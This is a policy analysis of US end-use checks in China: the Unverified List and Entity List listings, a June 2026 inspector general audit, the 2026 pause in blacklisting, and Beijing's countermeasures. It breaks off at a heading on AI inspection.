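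None of the 21 came from the Unverified List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named YMTC and SMEE as the only two Chinese additions that had been on it. The 21 were also not among the parties cleared that day, so they cannot have been among the 31 that BIS listed in October. Any of them could have been on the list only if BIS had added and removed it earlier, and BIS did not mention doing so.

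| Added to the Entity List | On the Unverified List at the time | Stated reason | Review of license applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Russian firms | Yes | Russia blocked checks for at least sixty days | Policy of denial |
| YMTC | Yes | Risk of diversion to Huawei, Hikvision and others | Presumption of denial |
| SMEE | Yes, until BIS verified it | Seeking American items for military modernization | Presumption of denial |
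| 21 AI chip entities | No | Seeking American items for military modernization | Presumption of denial, with controls on some foreign-made goods |

BIS's rule specifies a presumption of denial for the Chinese additions, rather than the policy of denial that applies to the Russian ones. International Trade Insights, a law firm's blog, reported a policy of denial for both.

Of the 36 additions in the Chinese rule, 34 were not on the Unverified List. Cambricon, for example, never had the option that BIS gave a university or a lens maker in October, which was to accept an end-use check and avoid the Entity List.

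### Whether the listings made cooperation less worthwhile

A threat, however severe, gives its target a reason to comply only if the target expects compliance to prevent the punishment. Writers on coercion call the implied promise to spare those who comply an "assurance".

The point can be put as a small calculation. Let *p* be the chance that a company goes on the Entity List if MOFCOM blocks the check, and *q* the chance that it goes on the list anyway after MOFCOM allows one. Let *L* be the damage a listing does, and *c* the cost to Beijing of admitting the inspector, in secrets or in pride. Opening the site pays only if

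(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that *L* is 100, *c* is 10 and *p* is 80 percent. For a lens maker that has attracted no interest in Washington, *q* might be 5 percent, so admitting the inspector reduces the expected loss by 75 at a cost of 10. For a memory maker that senators want blacklisted, *q* might be 75 percent, so the visit reduces the expected loss by only 5, less than its cost. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how BIS can weaken its own threat even if it always carries it out. The Russian listings gave Beijing a reason to raise its estimate of *p*, and the listings of YMTC and SMEE gave it a reason to raise its estimate of *q*.

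SMEE is the more damaging example. MOFCOM admitted an inspector to one of the most sensitive companies in China, the company passed, and BIS announced on the same day that it was removing SMEE from the Unverified List and adding it to the Entity List. The two decisions had different legal grounds, but that hardly matters to Beijing, since SMEE lost its American supplies just as it would have if MOFCOM had refused the check. BIS also wrote into the Unverified List rule that removal "does not preclude" a later addition to the Entity List, which was legally prudent but showed every other company how little a successful check guaranteed.

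YMTC's case is less clear because it probably had not passed a check, but its listing suggested that passing would have made no difference. Axelrod had publicly tied YMTC's fate to completing a check by December 6, and then the government listed it on grounds that a check could not have removed. A MOFCOM official deciding whether to open the next important site could reasonably conclude that the deadline had not mattered. China Daily's *US running rogue with abuse of export controls* (2022), an editorial written when the listing was only expected, treated it as a sign of escalation even though removals were also coming.

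The United States also gave up some leverage. While YMTC was on the Unverified List, it had a reason to lobby MOFCOM for an end-use check. After December 16, a check could no longer keep YMTC off the Entity List and would do little to get the company removed while the suspicions about Huawei remained.

BIS could reply that it kept its promise. Axelrod promised only that a company would come off the Unverified List after a successful check, and SMEE did come off it. He never offered protection from being listed on other grounds. Such protection would have been unwise, because a company could have shown an inspector a correctly installed machine and then sold to Huawei without risking a listing. BIS repeatedly said that the two listings had nothing to do with blocked checks, apparently to keep Axelrod's narrower promise believable.

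YMTC's listing should not have surprised anyone in Beijing either, since the senators had demanded it in July and the investigation was public knowledge. If MOFCOM already thought YMTC would probably be blacklisted regardless, it learned little from the listing about the risk to other companies. Cooperation had worked for the other 25 Chinese parties cleared that day, which ended up on neither list. One was a subsidiary of Naura, China's top maker of chipmaking equipment. According to Pan, the parent company had held initial talks with American officials.

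MOFCOM continued to admit inspectors afterward, which led to the removals of August 2023. This also supports BIS's position, because the ministry would hardly have arranged those visits if it had concluded that cooperation was useless.

The continued visits are weaker evidence for companies like SMEE. MOFCOM may have kept allowing checks at sites where the risk of a separate listing was low while becoming more reluctant about the few that Washington cared about most, which would barely change the total number of checks. The December listings probably weakened the assurance slightly for ordinary companies and a good deal for strategic ones. This is a problem for BIS because the companies whose equipment it most wants to see tend to have the least to gain from showing it.

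BIS could have limited the damage by keeping YMTC out of the sixty-day process. If officials already expected in October to blacklist it over Huawei, they could have waited and listed it for that reason alone, without first announcing a deadline for an inspection. They may not have known in October that they would list it, since the committee had to agree and the Hikvision drive turned up only in November. But Axelrod chose to issue the November 14 warning, and by naming YMTC as a company that could still avoid the Entity List through a check, he made the later listing look like a broken bargain.

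## What the checks in China cover and what the 2026 audit found

BIS could not always enforce a deadline for checks because it sometimes did not know which ones were overdue. On June 23, 2026, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reported that 99 checks on goods sent to China and Hong Kong had stayed open in BIS's records for months or years. Officers had never carried out 23 of them. BIS managers learned of the problem from the auditors.

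### The audit of June 2026

The auditors asked whether BIS was doing enough to enforce export controls on China. The June audit covers one part of that question, whether BIS made its post-shipment verifications on time and acted on bad results. If the auditors find problems with how BIS selects shipments of restricted goods, they will report on that separately.

The auditors took all 642 verifications from BIS's case-management system that BIS had approved between October 2019 and September 2024 for goods sent to China or Hong Kong. They checked whether staff had met the time limits and taken the required follow-up steps, and they interviewed a specialist and supervisors about the open files. This method tests BIS's office work but can't show whether officers judged the sites correctly. The public version of the audit doesn't include the number of checks that ended as favorable.

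In most of the other 76 open files, an officer had made the visit, but the specialist had not rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. BIS guidance requires this within ten days. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for two years or more. Because of these delays, specialists opened no investigative lead in five cases and left Chinese parties off the internal Watch List in 13. BIS corrected these cases after the auditors pointed them out.

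The goods behind the 23 missed checks were worth $1.75 million in total. The public version of the audit hides what they were and does not explain why each check was missed. But the auditors recommended that supervisors confirm that specialists have told officers to make each check, which suggests that some requests were never sent from Washington. If so, MOFCOM is unlikely to have obstructed those checks, because nobody would have asked it to arrange them.

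These lapses matter for the sixty-day policy because its first deadline runs from the date of the request. If a specialist forgets to send the request, the sixty days never start, and if nobody watches the file, the deadline can pass unnoticed. If, as Coonen reported, the United States must request a check on the mainland within 180 days of shipment, BIS also can't send a forgotten request a year late.

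The auditors blamed weak supervision. BIS had no routine for following a check from approval to closure, and its computer system does not alert anyone when a file is overdue, so supervisors have to open each record to see whether it is late. BIS has no plans to add alerts because it intends to overhaul its information systems, including this one. The auditors' office had found in March 2020 that some end-use checks stayed open for years because a supervisor had not given a final rating. BIS agreed to write procedures, and its guide to closing checks is dated November 2020. Staff later missed the time limits set in that guide.

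In June 2026, the office recommended that BIS have supervisors monitor each verification from approval to closure, and that they report open files and unfinished follow-up to the assistant secretary for export enforcement. BIS accepted both recommendations but rejected the overall finding that it had "not taken adequate action" on China, because the audit had examined only one part of its enforcement. It also said it was fixing weaknesses left by the previous administration.

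BIS has a point about the wording, since the 23 missed checks are less than 4 percent of the total and the audit did not cover its criminal cases or licensing. Its attempt to blame the Biden administration is weaker, because the audited period began during President Trump's first term and the office had reported the problem of stale files before Biden became president.

### How much of the trade BIS checks

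The audit also gives yearly counts for China and Hong Kong together.

| Fiscal year | Verifications | Exports to China and Hong Kong (millions) | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1.57 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 2.07 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2.02 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1.91 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1.79 | about 10,300 |

The auditors correctly describe this coverage as less than 1 percent, but even in fiscal 2023, the year with the highest coverage, BIS selected only about 0.01 percent of exports for a check.

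BIS objected to this kind of comparison in its reply to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia* (2026), saying that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, pose no security risk worth a visit. The objection is sound and applies to China too, but BIS did not offer a better denominator. A rough alternative is the number of active licenses for China, which Coonen put at roughly 4,000. If every check in fiscal 2023 had concerned a different license, BIS would have reached about 6 percent of them, close to the share GAO found for countries of concern two decades earlier. The true share must be lower, since BIS also checks sales that needed no license.

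The number of checks in China fell by 27 percent in fiscal 2024, and the audit gives no reason. BIS may have worked through a backlog in 2023, or MOFCOM may have become slower again. Worldwide, checks rose from 1,033 in 2013 to 1,509 in 2023, according to GAO. BIS completed 1,840 in fiscal 2025, but its annual report doesn't give the number in China.

### Three officers and the missing visits of 2021 and 2022

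Kurland's claim that China allowed no checks in the two years before October 7, 2022, was slightly too strong. But the 146 verifications that the auditors counted for fiscal 2021 and 2022 are not evidence against it, because they include checks in Hong Kong and checks that no officer carried out.

BIS had 11 export control officers abroad when Kurland testified, including two in Beijing and one in Hong Kong. If officers abroad made 88 percent of checks in 2023, as they did in fiscal 2025, they averaged about 120 each that year. At that rate, the Hong Kong officer alone could have made every check in the 2021 and 2022 totals without anyone visiting the mainland.

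The counts are also less clear because the auditors appear to have assigned each verification to the fiscal year in which BIS approved it. A check approved in August 2022 and made that November would count toward fiscal 2022, even though the visit took place after the new policy began.

The totals for fiscal 2020 and 2021 also suggest that the counts do not track mainland visits. They are identical, even though officers could still visit mainland sites for several months of fiscal 2020, before the pandemic. A count of mainland visits should have fallen sharply between the two years. The totals probably depend more on how many checks BIS wanted, and how many it could make in Hong Kong, than on how many China allowed.

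The recovery is hard to measure for the same reason. BIS approved 238 verifications in fiscal 2023, while Kurland claimed over 130 completed checks in China for nearly the same twelve months. The other hundred or so may have been in Hong Kong, which would mean MOFCOM was meeting most requests. Or they may have been mainland checks that MOFCOM had not yet arranged, which would mean nearly half the requests were still waiting. BIS's files should contain the place and date of every visit, but the published totals don't separate the mainland from Hong Kong or requests from visits, so the public record doesn't show how many mainland checks took place in any of the five years.

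A shortage of officers does not seem to explain the low numbers. The three officers in Beijing and Hong Kong made up 27 percent of BIS's officers abroad, but the 238 verifications were about 16 percent of the checks BIS made worldwide in 2023. Visits in China may take longer, because distances are long and each visit on the mainland goes through a ministry. BIS can add checks in other countries through the Sentinel program, in which two special agents based in the United States travel to places outside any officer's area.

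BIS's enforcement branch grew from 171 funded positions in 2013 to 247 in 2024, according to GAO, and Congress has since provided money to hire more export control officers. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted one in 2016. More officers in Beijing would help only if MOFCOM arranged more visits for them.

### What a small number of visits can find

A small sample can still be useful, depending on how BIS chooses the sites and how much warning it gives them. Suppose 100 Chinese sites have received American machines and five have diverted theirs. An officer visits ten of the 100 sites at random, without warning, and always recognizes diversion.

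The first site is honest with a probability of 95/100. If it is, 94 of the remaining 99 sites are honest, so the second is honest with a probability of 94/99, and so on. The chance that all ten are honest is

95/100 × 94/99 × … × 86/91 ≈ 0.58.

The officer who visits a tenth of the sites therefore has about a 42 percent chance of finding at least one diverter. More often than not, the officer would find no diversion in ten visits, even though one site in 20 was diverting goods.

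Targeting improves these odds. Suppose an analyst uses shipping records and intelligence to draw up a list of 40 suspicious sites, and four of the five diverters are on it. Ten visits to random sites on the list have a 70 percent chance of finding at least one diverter. If the analyst can narrow the list to 20 sites without losing any of the four, the chance rises to 96 percent.

Advance notice reduces the odds of catching a diverter. A diverter with a week's warning may borrow the machine back, or prepare papers saying that it broke and was scrapped. Suppose that half of the diverters visited deceive the officer this way.

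| How BIS chooses ten sites | Chance of finding a diverter, no notice | Chance if half the diverters can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 100 | 42% | 23% |
| From a list of 40 with four of the five diverters | 70% | 42% |
| From a list of 20 with four of the five diverters | 96% | 69% |

In this example, notice cancels the whole benefit of the 40-site list, but the 50 percent figure is invented. Notice also matters much less for some goods than for others, since a company can't easily bring back a large chipmaking tool in a week but can borrow a portable instrument from whoever has it. Notice does not help a company that has already sent its machine abroad.

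Rare diversion is much harder to find. If one shipment in 1,000 were diverted, 238 random checks would have about a 21 percent chance of finding even one case, and the 62 checks of fiscal 2022 would have had a 6 percent chance. BIS is therefore right to target suspicious companies instead of checking at random, but the failure rate at those companies shows little about the rest. Random checks would show roughly how common diversion is.

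### How BIS chooses its targets

The value of targeting depends on the quality of the list, and BIS can't show how good its lists are. In its audit on Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed the eight specialists who had selected the checks. None had done a risk assessment for their region or kept records of the analysis behind their choices. Supervisors said they reviewed the entries for accuracy but did not mention comparing them with BIS's priorities.

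The software makes the work harder because it cannot combine export data from different sources or flag shipments that match known warning signs. Some new specialists lack the clearance to search certain databases, so they work from spreadsheets that senior colleagues have prepared. A senior BIS official compared the search to "finding a needle in a haystack". Other BIS offices give specialists some better leads by passing on the names of companies that have come up in intelligence.

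BIS defended its targeting by noting that almost 20 percent of the 676 Russia-related checks had failed. The failures include 38 checks, or about 6 percent of the total, in which officers found signs of a violation, and 94 that they could not complete. An incomplete check may mean that a front company had vanished or only that a buyer had moved. Even the 6 percent does not show that the targeting was good, because there is no comparison group. BIS could create one by choosing a small share of its checks at random.

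The office also recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, arguing that a fixed number would push officers to rush their visits. The auditors replied that BIS already sets yearly targets for end-use checks. Their argument is stronger, because if BIS sets a target anyway, it might as well base it on risk.

The specialists in that audit were looking for goods that might reach Russia, but some of their practices would be wasteful in China. For example, searching for year-old shipments would be useless on the mainland if the 180-day limit applies.

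### The Unverified List since 2023

BIS's changes to the Unverified List also give some indication of how its checks have gone. BIS added 31 Chinese parties in October 2022 and 14 in March 2023, and its revisions since then have been smaller.

| Date | Chinese parties added | Chinese parties removed after verification |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 13 | 4 |
| July 2024 | 8 | 6 |
| October 2024 | 3 | 1 |
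| April 2025 | 5 | 2 |

BIS does not appear to have revised the list again in 2025 or 2026. Without new additions, MOFCOM faces no new pressure from the list, although the companies already on it still have a reason to ask for a visit.

Some of the companies added in December 2023 were large manufacturers. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Expands Export Administration Regulations, Adds 13 Entities to Unverified List* (2023) names two Fulian factories, one in a Foxconn industrial park in Nanning, and the Xiamen site of Plexus, an electronics manufacturer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Unverified List; Additions and Removals* (2024) reports that BIS removed both Fulian factories the following July after verifying them. For companies like these, being listed still seems to lead to a check, and much faster than for those listed in 2019.

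Of the 11 Chinese parties that BIS added in July and October 2024, five had addresses in Hong Kong and five in the Futian district of Shenzhen, which is known for its electronics markets. The July rule and the Federal Register (2024) list most of these addresses as single rooms or units in commercial and industrial buildings. In October 2022, by contrast, BIS had listed universities, laser makers and a memory manufacturer.

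BIS did not say why any of the 11 checks failed. But a firm that occupies one room in Futian is more likely to be a trader than the final user of what it buys. Regardless of what MOFCOM does, a check on such a firm can fail because the firm has moved out or can't say where it sent a shipment. If the addresses are a fair guide, intermediaries had become a larger part of the problem by 2024 and MOFCOM's refusals a smaller part. The sixty-day deadlines do little against intermediaries, because a trader that loses its American suppliers can close and reopen under another name.

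Some of these firms do pass. Bada Group, one of the Hong Kong companies, came off the list in April 2025 after BIS verified it, according to PolicyRisk's *BIS Shuffles 'Unverified' Naughty List* (2025). BIS had not verified a third Chinese company, Small Leopard Electronics, but removed it the same day because it was already on the Entity List. Crowell & Moring wrote that all five parties removed that day had been verified, but only four had been.

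### Whether Beijing's refusals have put any Chinese company on the Entity List

BIS put Small Leopard on the Unverified List in March 2023, and the End-User Review Committee moved it to the Entity List 19 months later. Export Compliance Daily (2024) connected the move to the 2022 policy, and at first this looks like the case the policy was designed for.

Small Leopard had taken part in a transaction with a firm that BIS now understood to be supplying an Iranian procurement network. The committee listed Small Leopard because it "repeatedly engaged in dilatory and evasive conduct" when giving information during end-use checks, both before and after BIS added it to the Unverified List, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities, Revision of an Entry, and Removal of Entries* (2024). The committee also listed Shenzhen Dragonfly Supply Chain, a closely connected company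 that has used the name Shenzhen Small Leopard Electronic. Both companies face a presumption of denial for all items subject to the EAR.

The rule contains no accusation that the Chinese government blocked anything. Section 744.11 already included evasive conduct by a company among its examples of grounds for listing before October 2022, so the committee could have listed Small Leopard without the new policy. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, Axelrod warned of consequences for "foreign parties" that evade checks and did not mention governments.

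YMTC and Shanghai Micro Electronics also moved from the Unverified List to the Entity List, and BIS said neither move was related to a blocked check. BIS does not appear to have added any Chinese party to the Entity List on the ground that its government prevented an inspection. It has publicly used that ground only against Russian firms.

The lack of Chinese cases could mean that the threat worked, since MOFCOM opened most of the sites on the October 2022 list and the committee had few refusals to punish. But the committee had at least one plausible candidate in AECC South Industry, a state-owned aircraft engine maker in Hunan province that BIS put on the Unverified List in February 2022. According to BIS, the company was still on the list in May 2024, well over a year after the December 6, 2022 deadline, and the next three revisions did not remove it.

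An officer could easily find a state-owned engine factory, so the check probably failed because MOFCOM did not arrange it or because the company could not account for its goods. BIS has not said which. If MOFCOM was responsible, BIS let the second deadline pass without carrying out its threat. If the company was responsible and had been evasive, the committee could have listed it for its own conduct, as it later listed Small Leopard. MOFCOM knows whether it refused a request, and if it did, it has seen that a refusal need not put a state-owned company on the Entity List.

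## Entity List additions held back in 2026 and China's countermeasures

The second sixty-day deadline threatens Chinese companies only while the United States is willing to put them on the Entity List. From October 2025 until late November 2026, BIS added no entities from any country to the list. Citing anonymous sources, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, published on June 16, 2026, reported that the End-User Review Committee had approved listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and other companies in 2025, but that the Commerce Department had not published the listings because the administration wanted to avoid more friction with Beijing.

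### The approved but unpublished listings

Reuters reported that more than 100 companies were held back, besides DeepSeek and CXMT. One source said at least 75 Chinese entities working on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and AI models had been through the committee. Several lesser-known Chinese firms were due to be listed as suppliers for Russian drones that came down in Poland in September 2025. Officials had also identified dozens of companies selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, though it is unclear whether the committee voted on them.

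DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for a cheap and capable AI model. That year a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to get advanced American chips illegally through shell companies in Southeast Asia. In 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of illicitly extracting capabilities from its Claude models to improve their own. OpenAI, also American, warned lawmakers that DeepSeek was targeting its models too. Both companies compete with DeepSeek. Their complaints came after the committee's decision, so they probably played no part in it. The allegations against CXMT are less specific. Under President Biden, the Pentagon designated it a Chinese military company, and Commerce was considering adding it to the Entity List by early 2025.

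These cases matter for the sixty-day policy even though none of the allegations concerns a blocked end-use check. A company listed over a blocked check would go through the same committee, and its listing would likewise have no legal effect until BIS published it in the *Federal Register*. BIS can evidently wait a year or more to publish an approved entry, so officials may still be able to stop a listing after the committee has voted for it.

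According to Reuters, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese parties. BIS did not comment on DeepSeek or CXMT, or directly explain the lack of updates, but said it used many tools, including the Entity List, "on a daily basis". Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) reported that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian had urged the United States to stop using trade and technology as weapons. It also quoted a Chinese expert who called the restraint, if real, "a positive signal".

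The pause broke sharply with earlier practice. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, found that BIS had made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. At that pace, it would have published about 11 rounds during the pause. The administration had also used the list readily at first. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts 143 additions between March and October 2025.

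BIS also stopped adding Russian and Iranian buyers, so fear of offending Beijing doesn't fully explain the pause. Miller & Chevalier attributes part of the bureau's general slowness to staff turnover and a long government shutdown. BIS still punished companies for breaking existing rules. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, and its South Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List since 2020. In June BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over products for Huawei. These penalties keep suppliers away from companies already on the list, but they don't make new listings more likely.

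### The trade truce

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce at Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. As one of its concessions, China lifted export controls on 15 of the 31 American companies it had listed that spring and suspended the controls on the other 16 for a year, according to MLex's *China to lift export controls on 15 US entities* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended its rule on majority-owned affiliates, now until January 10, 2027, which spared an estimated 20,000 companies in China, according to Koren and Spicher. Commerce also paused other export control actions affecting China. It is not public whether anyone promised Beijing that the United States would stop adding Chinese companies to the Entity List.

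The two governments held another round of trade talks in September 2026. On November 9 MOFCOM renewed its own suspensions for two months. They cover the 16 companies (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026) and 11 American firms on a separate "unreliable entity list" (Global Times, *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months*, 2026). Under the suspensions, Chinese firms are no longer banned from dealing with these companies, but they must still apply for permission case by case.

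The truce did not stop every American blacklist. In February 2026, before a planned trip by Trump to China, the Pentagon briefly posted an updated list of Chinese military companies. The National (2026) suggested that the additions might have been meant to put pressure on China before the two presidents met. The Pentagon issued an updated list in June, less than a month after the Beijing summit, that included the internet companies Alibaba and Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to The Jerusalem Post. Beijing retaliated within two weeks, but the September talks went ahead and both sides renewed their suspensions. The truce therefore survived a provocation that Washington had hesitated over for months. It might not survive 100 Entity List additions as easily, because the Pentagon's list restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing and imposes no formal sanctions.

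### The Megaspeed listings of November 2026

By November, members of both parties were attacking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the unpublished listings and Nvidia's sales to China. Shepardson (2026), in *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*, reported that Senator Tom Cotton had urged Lutnick to cut CXMT off from American technology, and that the White House had expressed complete confidence in Lutnick. The news site Axios had reported the day before that Lutnick had stalled a crackdown by Trump on companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. If so, the pause resulted at least partly from a disagreement within the administration.

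On November 23 BIS filed its first Entity List additions in 13 months. The seven companies are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and most of them belong to or are connected with Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that buys Nvidia chips and rents out computing power. Exporters now need a license to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a significant risk that the seven would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not claim that any diversion had taken place.

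One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's findings, drawn from company and customs records, that Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in June 2024 and that Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba described the payment as a deposit on rented computing power. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and it promised to fight the listing.

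In June 2025 Commerce agents and Singaporean law enforcement made an on-site end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Neither government has published the findings. BIS listed the company 17 months after the check. Although Singapore had supported the check, BIS took far longer to act than the roughly four months the sixty-day policy envisages for a blocked one.

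The additions show that BIS can still use the Entity List when political pressure is strong enough, even against a subsidiary of one of China's largest companies. They are weaker evidence that BIS is willing to list companies inside China, because all seven addresses are outside the country. By early December, BIS did not appear to have published an entry for DeepSeek or CXMT.

### What Beijing can do in return

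MOFCOM, the Chinese ministry that schedules American end-use checks, also issues China's export licenses, so it can respond to pressure from BIS by restricting exports. Its strongest leverage is its control over rare earths, metals that carmakers, chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. China mines most of the world's supply and refines nearly all of the heavier ones.

In April 2025 MOFCOM began to require export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Within two months some foreign carmakers halted production lines for lack of magnets. That October, after the American rule on affiliates, MOFCOM announced much wider controls that covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials. It suspended these for a year under the truce but kept the April license requirements. As with inspections, MOFCOM can delay an application without refusing it. A delayed license can stop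 an American factory in weeks, while an Entity List entry may take years to weaken a Chinese company that has stocks and other suppliers.

Beijing can also blacklist individual companies. On June 22, 2026, in reply to the Pentagon's update, MOFCOM barred exports of dual-use items (goods with both civil and military uses) to ten American firms, listed in Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). Most work in defense or drones, including Oshkosh Defense and Red Cat Holdings, but two, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are trying to build a rare-earth supply outside China. Cutting those two off from Chinese equipment and materials could help preserve the dependence that gives Beijing its leverage. The ban also applies to people in other countries who pass on Chinese dual-use goods, much as the EAR apply to American goods after export. The ban and measures the finance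 ministry announced that day brought the number of American targets to 56, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026).

A third countermeasure came in spring 2026, when Beijing instructed Chinese businesses to ignore US sanctions after the United States sanctioned independent Chinese oil refineries. Kharon (2026) interviewed Fisher-Owens, a specialist in export controls, about the consequences for American exporters, who until then could make a Chinese distributor disclose the full names of its end users. Fisher-Owens expected such disclosure to become harder to get, although some distributors would keep cooperating to please their suppliers.

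The instruction concerned financial sanctions, which fall under a different body of American law from the EAR. If Beijing extended it to export controls, a Chinese buyer could get into trouble at home for signing a UVL statement. BIS would then lose some of its information on buyers even if MOFCOM let every inspector in.

### China's own list for unverified buyers

China has also built a counterpart to the Unverified List. Its regulations on dual-use exports, in force since December 1, 2024, allow MOFCOM to check the end users of Chinese goods abroad. MOFCOM may put foreign importers or end users on a "watch list" if they do not cooperate within the time allowed and the ministry cannot verify who is using the goods or for what.

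MOFCOM put 20 Japanese entities on this list on June 29, 2026, including Mitsui E&S and the drone company Terra Drone. According to Global Times' *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list* (2026), Chinese exporters can no longer use general licenses for these customers or get an export certificate by registering and filing information. They have to apply for an individual license, submit a risk assessment of the buyer, and promise in writing that the goods will not add to Japan's military capabilities. MOFCOM reviews the applications more strictly and rejects any that involve a military user or purpose.

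| | US Unverified List | China's watch list |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for listing | BIS cannot complete a check, for reasons outside the US government's control | MOFCOM cannot verify the end user or end use because the buyer did not cooperate |
| Simplified permissions | Exporters lose license exceptions | Exporters lose general licenses and certificates by registration |
| Written promise | The buyer signs a UVL statement for license-free goods | The exporter gives a commitment with its license application |
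| Goods that are not dual-use | Covered if subject to the EAR | Not covered |
| Harsher list | Entity List, decided by a committee of several departments | Export control list, announced by MOFCOM |

Beijing can hardly object to the principle behind the US Unverified List, because both governments now claim the right to make trade harder for foreign buyers they cannot verify. China lists buyers only for their own conduct, however, while the US list also includes companies whose governments would not arrange a visit. MOFCOM does not appear to have published a timetable like the US sixty-day policy for moving companies from its watch list to its control list.

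The Japanese case gives little sign that inspection was the real issue. On the same day, MOFCOM added another 20 Japanese entities to its export control list and said both measures were meant to curb Japanese "neo-militarism", according to Xinhua's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026). Xinhua mentioned no attempt to visit any of the 40. Two groups of exactly 20, announced together during a dispute over Japan's rearmament and Taiwan, look more like diplomatic pressure than the results of failed checks. American listings can attract the same suspicion, though BIS could at least point to requests it had sent and removals that followed completed checks.

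MOFCOM does not appear to have put any American company on the watch list, and it added the ten firms of June 22 directly to the control list. But if BIS revives its deadlines, MOFCOM could respond under the regulations by asking to inspect American users of Chinese rare earths, some of them defense contractors, and restricting those that refuse.

### Lost credibility or a bargaining asset

The argument that the threat has lost credibility starts from what MOFCOM has already seen when an American request arrives. BIS left a state-owned engine maker on the Unverified List long after the deadline, then left DeepSeek off the Entity List after the committee had approved adding it. If the United States will not list a company that it accuses of helping the Chinese military, it is unlikely to list a laser maker because an inspector could not get an appointment. By 2026 a company might refuse to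 cooperate and face no penalty, which added to the problem in December 2022 that it might be blacklisted even after cooperating.

In the earlier example of an obscure lens maker, Beijing lost 10 by admitting an inspector but reduced its expected loss from a listing by 75. If the chance of a listing after a refusal falls from 80 percent to 10 percent, admitting the inspector reduces that expected loss by only 5, so Beijing does better to refuse.

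Kurland, who defended the sixty-day policy before the Senate in 2024 and has since left Commerce, told Reuters that the pause showed trade policy "overshadowing" a critical national security tool. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, compared the list to whack-a-mole, in which the player has to keep hitting. Without updates, the list gradually stops identifying buyers that change their names. Koren and Spicher, of the same institute, give the example of Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to obtain electronics for Iranian weapons. The company changed its name in 2022 and again in 2024, and BIS had to amend the entry each time.

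The opposing argument is that a listing gives Washington the most leverage before it is imposed, as YMTC's case suggests. BIS could add the more than 100 approved names within days, since it needs no public consultation, and Beijing has known about them at least since the *Reuters* article. If holding them back keeps rare earths flowing to American factories, the administration may gain more by waiting than by publishing the listings.

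Beijing has named the 16 American companies whose listings it suspended, tied their relief to the trade talks, and set a date on which the relief ends unless it is renewed. Each company knows what it stands to lose and has a reason to lobby Washington to keep the truce. Commerce, by contrast, has not acknowledged the listings it is holding back, most of the companies cannot be sure they are on the list, and Beijing has no deadline for offering something. A threat can work without such formalities, but the other side has to know what would trigger it.

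Delaying a listing may also make it much less effective once BIS publishes it. DeepSeek and CXMT have known since June 2026 that they may be listed, and can use the delay to stockpile American goods they can still legally buy and to find other suppliers. Meanwhile, American firms may keep selling to the lesser-known companies without realizing that the committee has judged those companies a risk.

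The bargaining argument is therefore plausible for rare earths but weak for inspections. There is no public sign that American negotiators have asked for better access to Chinese sites in return for holding back listings. They also could not easily use the same listings to secure both rare earths and inspections. If Beijing is supplying rare earths on the understanding that Chinese companies stay off the Entity List, listing a company over a blocked check would put that supply at risk.

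BIS could still add companies to the Unverified List on its own. But its apparent inactivity on the list began six months before the Busan truce, so the truce cannot be the only reason it stopped pressing for checks.

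## Whether inspection access could be used to press a foreign AI project

The sixty-day policy could in principle apply to an AI developer. The United States would ask a foreign government to admit inspectors to a laboratory or data center, and if that government refused, Washington would cut off the laboratory's access to American chips, software and equipment. This would need no new law, because since October 2022 the End-User Review Committee has been able to put a company on the Entity List when its government persistently blocks an end-use check. BIS does not appear to have tried this with any AI developer. Commerce has held back a listing of DeepSeek, but that listing rests on other allegations.

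### Inspection demands in writing on AI deterrence

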